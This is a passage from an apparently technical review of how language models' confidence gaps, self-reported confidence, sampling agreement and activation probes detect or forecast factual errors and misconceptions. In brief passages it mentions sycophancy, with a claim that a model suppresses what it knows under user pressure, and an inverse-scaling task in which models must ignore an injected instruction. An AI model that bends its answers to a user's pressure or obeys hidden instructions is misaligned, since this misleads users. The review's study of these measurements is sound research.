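Sanchez describes the rise from 0.257 to 0.771 as removing noise and improving "factual discrimination". With six items, a few changes of rank are enough to produce this rise, and the medical scores rise and fall with no clear pattern. The interpretation has also changed since the paper, where a higher correlation meant that the model's confidence followed human false beliefs more closely, which is an odd definition of factual improvement. The toolkit's documentation treats the ratio between confidence in true and false statements as a sign of whether the model "believes" a fact.

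The same documentation makes a stronger claim that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "knows the truth" but suppresses it, based on its scores of 0.900 on bias and 0.047 on sycophancy. The bias items come from BBQ, a social-stereotype benchmark, while the sycophancy items concern philosophy, language technology and politics. A high score on one set doesn't establish that the model knew the answers in the other. To support the claim, a tester would have to measure the gap on each item without pressure from a user, then repeat the item with that pressure.

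### Students' wrong answers

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* uses much more human data, covering 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects. At least 50 students answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them were right. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored the options with lettered prompts and with cloze prompts, averaging the cloze scores per token, and converted the scores into probabilities. They then correlated the probabilities of the three wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. The table also shows how often a model that answered wrongly chose the students' most common wrong answer, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

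| Model | Correlation, lettered | Correlation, cloze | Same top wrong answer, lettered | Same top wrong answer, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.13 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 58.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 59.3% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 54.2% | 43.7% |

Models and students rank distractors in modestly similar orders. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation in the study, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Qwen2.5-72B it was 0.302 with lettered prompts, so the model and the students ordered about 65% of distractor pairs the same way, against 50% by chance. With cloze prompts, they agreed on about 58%. This agreement is detectable over thousands of questions but far too weak to predict what students would choose on any one of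 them.

The researchers suggest that models' answers match students' answers more closely with lettered prompts because students also compare the options side by side. Faults in cloze scoring are another likely reason. Qwen2.5-72B gave 435 wrong answers with lettered prompts and 1,323 with cloze prompts, although its knowledge was the same. Many of the extra errors probably come from the length or phrasing of the options, and these would have little in common with students' errors.

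Even the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose the students' most common wrong answer in 51.6% of its errors with lettered prompts. The researchers conclude that small models could help write distractors cheaply. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because many of the small model's 1,781 errors were on questions that the largest model answered correctly.

The study also reports an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. Random choices would probably score about 0.6, so Qwen2.5-72B's score of 0.783 is less impressive than it looks. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.648 with cloze prompts while spreading its errors almost evenly over the distractors (39%, 32% and 29%).

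These correlations are weaker than those in *Confidence Cartography*, but the studies don't contradict each other. The interval around Sanchez's correlation of 0.652 includes 0.3, and he compared different topics, while the student study compared distractors to the same question. The student study also left out the correct answers, so it tests only the wrong-answer half of the confidence gap. It supports using common student errors as distractors, but it doesn't establish that a negative gap marks a misconception.

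### Why a model's misconceptions need not be human ones

A model can have a misconception that no person shares. Krestnikov's models learned whatever false rule the training text contained, and a model can learn a rule that a programmer invented as readily as one that pupils believe. Errors in automatically generated training data could teach a larger model such misconceptions. A test built only from human errors would miss them, and they would lower the correlation between the gap and human beliefs even if the gap measured them perfectly.

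A model can make a human-like error without having a misconception. Suppose a model and most students choose the same answer to a physics question, and it is marked wrong. The students may believe that heavier objects fall faster, while the model may choose the answer because its wording is common. The answer may also be partly right, or the answer key may be wrong and the students and the model correct.

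A list of human errors is still a good source of candidates, but the tester has to check whether each one is stable in the model, and should include some distractors that no person is known to choose.

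## What the model's own signals show when no answer key exists

Measuring the confidence gap requires an answer key, and most user questions don't have one. Without a key, a tester can measure a model's confidence in its answer using token probabilities, repeated samples, confidence stated in words or internal activations. These signals often detect guesses, but misconceptions are harder to detect because the model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, as it would a well-learned correct answer.

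### The gap between the two highest answers

The top-two gap is the log-probability of the model's most probable answer minus that of its second most probable answer. It needs no key and is never negative. Output consistency, another key-free score, measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

Here M is the number of answers and H is the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ p log p. The score is 0 if all answers are equally probable and 1 if one answer has all the probability. The table gives both scores for the four invented profiles of a model asked for Australia's capital.

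| Invented profile | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Confidence gap | Top-two gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +1.67 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Flat | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Split | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Reversed | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.67 | 1.67 | 0.44 |

The clear and reversed profiles contain the same three probabilities in a different order, so any score that ignores which city has which probability is the same for both. If the correct answer is one of the top two, the top-two gap is the confidence gap without the sign that distinguishes knowledge from a misconception.

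A small top-two gap is still a useful warning, since a model with the flat or split profile could easily answer wrongly. How well the warning works depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a key-free signal detects errors from ignorance with an AUROC of 0.90 but detects misconceptions at 0.50, no better than chance. Its overall AUROC would be 0.82 on a benchmark where misconceptions cause a fifth of the errors, but only 0.58 on one where they cause four-fifths.

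### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) built a test on which confident errors are common. Contracts and manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in only one place. A model given a different passage may assume the usual meaning. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list, and it answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

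Their most controlled questions each had four options and used invented vocabulary from a trading desk or a restaurant group. When given no definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for made-up words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning.

The model's first answer was wrong on 229 of 761 questions. On 93 of those (41%), ten further samples all repeated the same wrong answer. A check based on disagreement between samples can at best rank these errors level with correct answers, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Even if the check ranked every other error above every correct answer, its AUROC could not exceed 0.80.

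The measured values were much lower. Wu and Xiao compared three key-free signals on 456 of the questions.

| Signal | AUROC, all 456 questions | AUROC, redefined common words |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.616 | 0.557 |
| Entropy of the ten votes | 0.616 | 0.557 |
| Stated confidence | 0.617 | 0.463 |

Supplying the missing definition raised accuracy on the 761 questions from 69.9% to 96.6%. A definition that the model wrote from its own prior knowledge raised it only to 70.8%, fixing 86 errors and introducing 79. With the supplied definitions, confidence also distinguished correct from wrong answers better. For Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer, the AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the invented vocabularies and from 0.636 to 0.868 on real contracts. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the higher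 AUROC may come from a different mix of errors rather than better self-assessment.

An answer key made a large difference even with a much smaller model. When Qwen2.5-7B had not seen the definition, the probability it gave to the correct option predicted DeepSeek's errors on the 456 questions with an AUROC of 0.848. Without the key, Qwen's uncertainty predicted two larger models' errors on the redefined words with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54. The two results cover different sets of questions, so the true difference may be smaller.

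These errors are not quite misconceptions, because the usual meaning of a word is correct elsewhere and the model had no way to learn the local one. But they show that an error can be stable and confident without a false belief behind it. Models drafted both the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 of the synthetic questions, both agreed with the key on 18.

On ordinary trivia, stated confidence can separate correct from wrong answers far better than agreement among repeated samples. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 TriviaQA questions. After they corrected for benchmark errors, stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three extra samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. These figures rest on only nine errors from one model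 and eight from the other. In six of the 17 errors, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer. Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request, since asking for it again with an equivalent prompt moved the confidence for 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Stated confidence did much worse in a larger comparison. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models the same French two-option general-knowledge questions that an earlier study had given to people. The models answered 65.9% correctly with an average stated confidence of 85.9%, while people answered 72.2% correctly with 79.3% confidence. Stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.573 for the models and 0.714 for the people.

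Hou and colleagues then reran most of the models and read the token probabilities of the two options. In the 41 models for which both options appeared often enough among the 20 most probable tokens, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same items. Token probabilities did better in 39 of the 41. They chose the cut-off for "often enough" after seeing the data, but the AUROC was still 0.705 across all 48 models with a calculable value. With only two options, ranking answers by the chosen option's probability gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two probabilities. So this gap can be a decent warning of errors on ordinary questions without an answer key.

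The two kinds of confidence barely agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.16 within models, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Betting was no better as a test of confidence. In a separate task, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same wager, and reruns with relabelled wagers suggested that most of those 37 were choosing by label.

Model size may explain part of the contrast with the trivia results. In *CogBattery*, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was close to the human value, although the estimate is imprecise with so few models.

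### Dividing confidence among self-written distractors

A model that lacks knowledge may accept almost any answer placed in front of it. DINCO, the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, uses this tendency to correct inflated confidence. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and writes several alternative answers. The main experiments used five alternatives.
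2. In separate prompts, the model judges whether each answer is correct. Its confidence is the token probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No", a score known as P(True). If the provider hides token probabilities, the model states a number instead.
3. A second, smaller model checks how the answers relate in meaning. An alternative counts for less if it repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer.
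4. The method divides confidence in the main answer by the weighted total for all the answers, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
5. It averages the result with the share of five fresh samples that match the main answer.

Two invented models that both answer "Sydney" show what the division does. All the alternatives have full weight.

| Invented model | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Total | Corrected confidence in Sydney |
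|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| With a misconception | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The correction works on the guessing model because its confidence values are incoherent, rating each of three cities as probably the capital. The other model is wrong, but its confidence values are coherent, so the division barely changes them. If all five fresh samples also name Sydney, the final score rises to 0.97. The paper expects total confidence to be similar for correct answers and misconceptions, so the method is designed to address ignorance, not misconceptions.

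Its experiments covered free-form text, both short trivia answers and long biographies, and needed no labelled answers. In the table, "sampling" is the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one, measured with the same number of model calls as DINCO. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy.

| Model and task | Calibration error, sampling | Calibration error, DINCO | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, DINCO |
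|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, SimpleQA | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.162 | 0.076 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

DINCO roughly halved the calibration error in each case, but it clearly improved the ranking of errors only on TriviaQA. For GPT-4.1, using the probability of the written answer gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.800. Without token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC for the same model fell to 0.605, well below that of sampling. The method is therefore more useful for lowering inflated confidence than for finding wrong answers. It also depends on the second model, since removing the meaning checks lowered the TriviaQA AUROC from 0.879 to 0.810.

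### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer with labelled questions can train a model to estimate its own chance of being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a small set of trainable weights and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Before the model answered, the probe predicted the probability that the model would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics absent from training.

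Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73 with it. The two figures come from different formats as well as different stages of training, so training alone may not account for the whole rise.

On medical questions, the trained estimates from Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably chose a wrong option, the estimate was often high. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, even though the model's true probability of choosing the correct option was far lower on many questions. The model had learned to estimate well how concentrated its answers would be, but that concentration does not distinguish the clear profile from the reversed one.

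In arithmetic, by contrast, the estimates followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test topics, which were all kinds of calculation. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the estimates followed consistency again. Across individual questions too, the estimates followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training data.

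One explanation is that the model learns how often it is right on familiar kinds of question, but on other kinds can use only how concentrated its answers are. Yax and colleagues argue that a false belief and a true one may produce the same internal signal, in which case confident errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Their evidence supports this for new topics but doesn't prove it in general. They tested relatively small models that answered without reasoning, and a differently trained probe might find a signal that theirs missed.

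### Probes on correct and incorrect answers

Cho and colleagues found a signal for misconceptions, at least on questions like those used in training. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions whose wrong answers include popular myths. Using teacher forcing, they fed each model a question with a correct or an incorrect answer and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained a probe to separate the two groups and tested it on other questions.

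Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. The table compares some of these probes with three scores based on a model's output. Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
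|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on sets covering science, common sense and fact-checking. A simplified probe, which classifies an activation only by whether it is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones, scored 0.91 to 0.97. Output scores failed mainly where the wrong answers were popular falsehoods, as expected if the model favours those falsehoods.

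A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets, whereas a probe that detected truth in general should also work on new datasets. The TruthfulQA probe scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and fabricated answers, so it tended to rank fabricated answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that each dataset contains a signal for correctness, but in a different direction in the model's activations.

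Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth helped considerably in the larger, instruction-tuned models, where AUROCs reached 0.73 to 0.91. Mistral-7B improved from 0.39 to 0.81. GPT-2 stayed at 0.50. The GPT-2 models were smaller and also weren't instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

The TruthfulQA result could mean that the model encodes a myth as false even while favouring it, or that the probe learned from its labels what a popular myth looks like. In the second case, the probe would be useful for catching myths but would not show that the model has the correct knowledge. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation, and the probe still worked on unseen paraphrases, but the poor transfer means the second reading is still possible. A more direct test would score the probe only on questions where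 the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

Shifting Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction changed its error rate on freely written answers from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore plays a modest part in producing answers.

The trained estimates in Yax and colleagues' experiments and the probes here agree more than they first appear to, because in both, labelled examples helped most on questions close to the training data. If a developer already knows which kinds of misconception to expect, a probe trained on them may catch more of the same kind. New kinds of misconception are harder to catch, and an early warning would be most valuable for them.

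### Looking for the correct answer inside the model

Scoring whether an answer looks correct doesn't show whether the model had a better answer available. *The Shape of Wisdom* investigates this using 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. For each answer, it averages the activations from all the questions to which the model gave that answer, and this average is the answer's "centroid". From about the middle of the network onwards, most questions' activations lie closest to the centroid of the answer the model is about to give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

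When a model wrongly answers "Chile", its activations are usually close to those for other questions answered with "Chile", but the correct answer's centroid may still be near. The correct centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, where the model later picks the right option in multiple choice, and 4 to 8 in errors with no such sign of knowledge. This rank separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82.

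The rank of the correct answer among the model's output probabilities did equally well, at 0.77 to 0.82, so reading the activations added little. Both ranks require the answer key, so they can help a developer decide whether a benchmark error comes from missing knowledge, but they can't be used to flag an error for a user.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) found a larger difference between internal and expressed knowledge. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. If the score is the answer's log-probability, this is the share of pairs with a positive confidence gap. If the score comes from a probe, the same definition measures internal knowledge, so the two measures are directly comparable.

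For each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the researchers sampled 1,000 free-form answers from a model and used another language model to grade them. They added the correct answer if the model never produced it. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. For this question, the table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored three of the six candidate answers, and how many of the eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer each method ranked correctly.

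| Scoring method | Volvo Buses (correct) | Volvo (correct) | BMW (wrong) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
| Same, normalised for length | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.873 | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, even though the summed gap between "Volvo" and "BMW" is −4.15, which looks like a strong misconception. This example is weak evidence because both correct answers repeat a word from the question, and a probe could have learned to favour that. The averages across three models and four types of fact are better evidence. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output-based score did, and its average relative advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to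 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. If the probe is right about these, the model knew the answers but failed to give them, and a negative confidence gap alone would misclassify these errors. *The Shape of Wisdom* cites other work that found almost no difference between internal and expressed knowledge on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU. Hidden knowledge may therefore be common for obscure names that a model rarely produces and uncommon when the answer options are provided.

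Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%, so the probe's practical benefit was small. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, which requires an answer key.

### Labels and freely written answers

Some methods need labelled answers only for training and can then score new questions without an answer key. Others need the correct answer to each question they score, so they can't be used for live warnings.

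| Method | Labelled answers for training | Correct answer to the question being scored | Tested on freely written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and stated confidence, Wu and Xiao | No | No | No, four options |
| Stated confidence, Meyer and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Token probabilities, Hou and colleagues | No | No | No, two options |
| DINCO | No | No | Yes, short answers and biographies |
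| Trained self-prediction, Yax and colleagues | Yes | No | No, four or ten options |
| Probes, Cho and colleagues | Yes | No | No, fixed answers under teacher forcing |
| Centroid rank, *The Shape of Wisdom* | No | Yes | Yes, but only 62 possible answers |
| Probe, Gekhman and colleagues | Yes | Only to measure knowledge | Yes, short answers |

When a probe is moved from fixed answers to free writing, someone has to decide which of the model's answers are correct, usually by using another language model as judge. Cho and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of judge can change the measured performance substantially. If the judge makes the same error as the model, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

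A developer who wants to use a probe as a warning should test it on the model's own answers, on entire topics left out of the probe's training, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The developer should also report results separately for errors the model repeats in every sample. An overall AUROC could look good merely because the probe detects guesses, which the top-two gap can often detect without labels.

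## Whether gaps forecast errors later in training or in larger models

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to find its errors in advance by testing a smaller model or a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Confidence gaps in the earlier model could help if they predict which questions the later model will get wrong and which wrong answer it will choose. Such forecasts would be most useful for questions that the earlier model answers correctly but the later one does not, since predicting that hard questions will stay hard is of little use. No study seems to have tested this directly, but several answer part of the question.

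### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues investigated why accuracy on benchmarks is so hard to predict from the amount of computation used in training (the "compute"). They used five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed compute across the models and checkpoints of a family. They did this for a chain of scores, each derived from the one before:

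1. The log-probability of the correct answer.
2. The probability of the correct answer. This puts the models in the same order as the first score, so its rank correlation with compute is the same.
3. The renormalised probability, which is the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options. It depends on the wrong options too.
4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. It discards the size of every difference.

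On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the first two scores had a rank correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. The renormalised probability reached that level on only 40% of questions, and accuracy on even fewer. The same ordering held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, family and statistic tested.

The last step loses information because the model can be right or wrong with the same share of the probability on the correct answer. With four options, the model is always right if that share is above 0.5 and always wrong if it is below 0.25. At 0.4, the model is right if the three distractors have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has 0.6.

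These movements among distractors don't cancel out over many questions in their effect on accuracy. Suppose that on two questions the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and distractors A and B have 0.25 each. In a larger model, 0.10 moves from B to A on the first question and from A to B on the second. The average probability of each distractor is still 0.25, but the larger model gets both questions wrong.

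The confidence gap also depends on the model's confidence in the wrong answers, so its relation with compute is probably weakened too, though Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test this.

### When both answers gain probability

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute increased. One likely reason is that a better model learns what kind of answer a question calls for. If it learns that a question about Australia's capital needs the name of a city, Canberra and Sydney both become more probable. But among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the incorrect options varied by several orders of magnitude.

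The invented example below shows how a correct answer can gain probability and still lose.

| Invented model | Correct answer | Distractor | Confidence gap | Renormalised probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.69 | 0.67 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.45 |

The correct answer became five times as likely, but the distractor became twelve times as likely, so the large model gets the question wrong. A tester who tracked only the correct answer would have expected an improvement, and the small model's gap of +0.69 would not have raised concern either. The difference in growth rates could have warned of the error, but measuring it requires at least two earlier models and a separate record for each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate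 accurately.

### Errors that grew with model size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported an early case of errors that become more common in larger models. On its 817 questions about popular myths, the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

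Some of this decline comes from the scoring, which favors smaller models because it counts evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful and their answers were less informative. The multiple-choice version removes that advantage. It adds up the probabilities a model gives to the true and false reference answers and scores the model by the true answers' share of the total, which is close to a pooled confidence gap. On this version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was still 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million parameters.

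The researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which puts that model at a disadvantage against smaller GPT-3 models. This filtering explains less of the decline in other model families. The researchers attribute the decline to larger models being better at predicting human text, including the falsehoods in it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. For ten of the winners, the score was the average negative logarithm of the correct option's renormalised probability. The organisers also tested the submissions on private model families, so that a task couldn't win because of one family's quirks. People who checked a sample of each winning task agreed with its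 answer key at least 98% of the time.

One winning task, Resisting Correction, asks the model to copy a sentence containing a misspelling such as "prios". Larger models more often wrote "priors", apparently because they had learned the usual spelling more firmly. Another, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary questions, and a model that overlooks the word answers the original question. McKenzie and colleagues call this easier question a "distractor task". Some of the other winning tasks included solved examples that suggested the wrong rule, and others drew on bad reasoning common in human text.

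The trend reversed on many of these tasks when researchers tested a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can ignore the distractor.

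The curves include only four PaLM sizes, so whether a curve is U-shaped depends heavily on the largest model. Recovery was also often incomplete. On Resisting Correction, for example, the largest model was no better than the smallest. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves, so the direction of a trend can depend on the prompt.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found similar curves within an ordinary benchmark. They sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As model size increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out in smaller models, so overall accuracy barely changed until performance on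 both hard and easy questions began to improve.

Wu and Lo's method of sorting questions may have produced part of this pattern. They defined difficulty by the smaller models' average score. If the smallest models start near chance on every question, the questions with the lowest averages will tend to be those on which scores then fell. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average of 0.18 to the correct answer and 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation, a gap of about −0.48. Wu and Lo conclude that the models overlooked "doesn't". But the models also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, which that explanation doesn't fit.

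Evidence about recent models is thin. McKenzie and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking, but still "corrected" a misspelling that it should have copied. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't establish how models from 2025 or 2026 would do. Anyone who reran the tasks would also have to check whether the published examples were in the models' training data. The 22 models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still made many errors by choosing popular wrong answers.

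### Extending a falling gap

These reversals make it risky to extrapolate a falling gap linearly. In the invented example, the gap fell by 0.88 from the small model to the large one, and another step of the same size would take it to −1.06. But if both answers' probabilities kept growing at the same rates, the correct answer's would reach 0.50 and the distractor's an impossible 1.44. At least one of these rates must change, and the gap alone doesn't show which. If the next model gave the correct answer 0.60 and the distractor 0.20, the gap would be +1.10 and the error would be gone.

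It also isn't safe to assume that a rising gap will keep rising in larger models. On Prompt Injection, a contest task in which the model must ignore an instruction hidden in its input, performance first improved with model size and then got worse.

A falling gap is still a good reason to test the next model on that question and related ones. There is more reason for concern if the same wrong answer gains on the correct one under several wordings and in more than one model family. But a falling gap doesn't establish that the next model will get the question wrong, so the developer should measure the gap again once that model exists.

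Forecasts of average accuracy can be much more reliable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to smaller training runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute to within 3 percentage points on average. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. This result is compatible with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, because a curve fitted directly to accuracy can absorb the effect of shifts in probability among distractors if that effect changes smoothly with compute. The curve still doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong.

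### Subtracting a distractor at small scale

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared how well a version of the gap and simpler scores work as forecasts. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then used the small models to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate model at 1 billion parameters, with accuracy averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Simply ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer about 80% of the time.

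They also tried several scores based on probabilities:

| Score | Definition, averaged over questions |
|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct answer |
| Total probability | Sum of the probabilities of all listed answers, right and wrong |
| Normalised correct probability | Correct answer's share of that sum |
| Margin | Probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest distractor |

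The margin is a confidence gap measured in probabilities instead of logarithms. At most small scales, it did no better than the probability of the correct answer alone, and on five benchmarks it did worse. The total probability also did at least as well as any other score, although it counts right and wrong answers equally. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text about the subject a model was trained on. That would fit with the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rising together, since a small model may become familiar with a subject before it can tell the answers apart.

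When the small models had more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy, the margin and the normalised probability tended to overtake the other two scores. So subtracting the distractor seems to help only once a model is fairly close to the target, which limits how early the warning can come.

This result concerns the ranking of training collections by average accuracy. It doesn't rule out that the gap predicts individual errors better than the correct answer's probability does, especially since that probability contains no information about which wrong answer the model will choose.

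### Forecasts for single questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do make predictions for single questions. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability increases linearly with the logarithm of compute. If d and z are both 1, a model with ability 0 has a 0.27 probability of answering correctly, and a model with ability 2 has a 0.73 probability.

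The researchers used the *DataDecide* models and ten benchmarks with 37,682 questions. They estimated the difficulty of the questions from models trained on five of the text collections. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions per benchmark and then predicted the probability of the correct choice on the rest. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured values. Abilities estimated from easy questions also predicted how average performance on harder ones would change with compute.

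This does test the formula on unseen models, but the formula isn't suited to the errors that a confidence gap is supposed to catch. In the simpler version, where d is 1 for every question, a more able model always has a higher chance of being right, so the formula can't represent a question on which models get worse as they grow. It also treats all wrong answers alike, though Truong and colleagues mention as future work versions that distinguish between them. Finally, it needs difficulties measured on earlier models, so it can't be used on a question that no model has answered.

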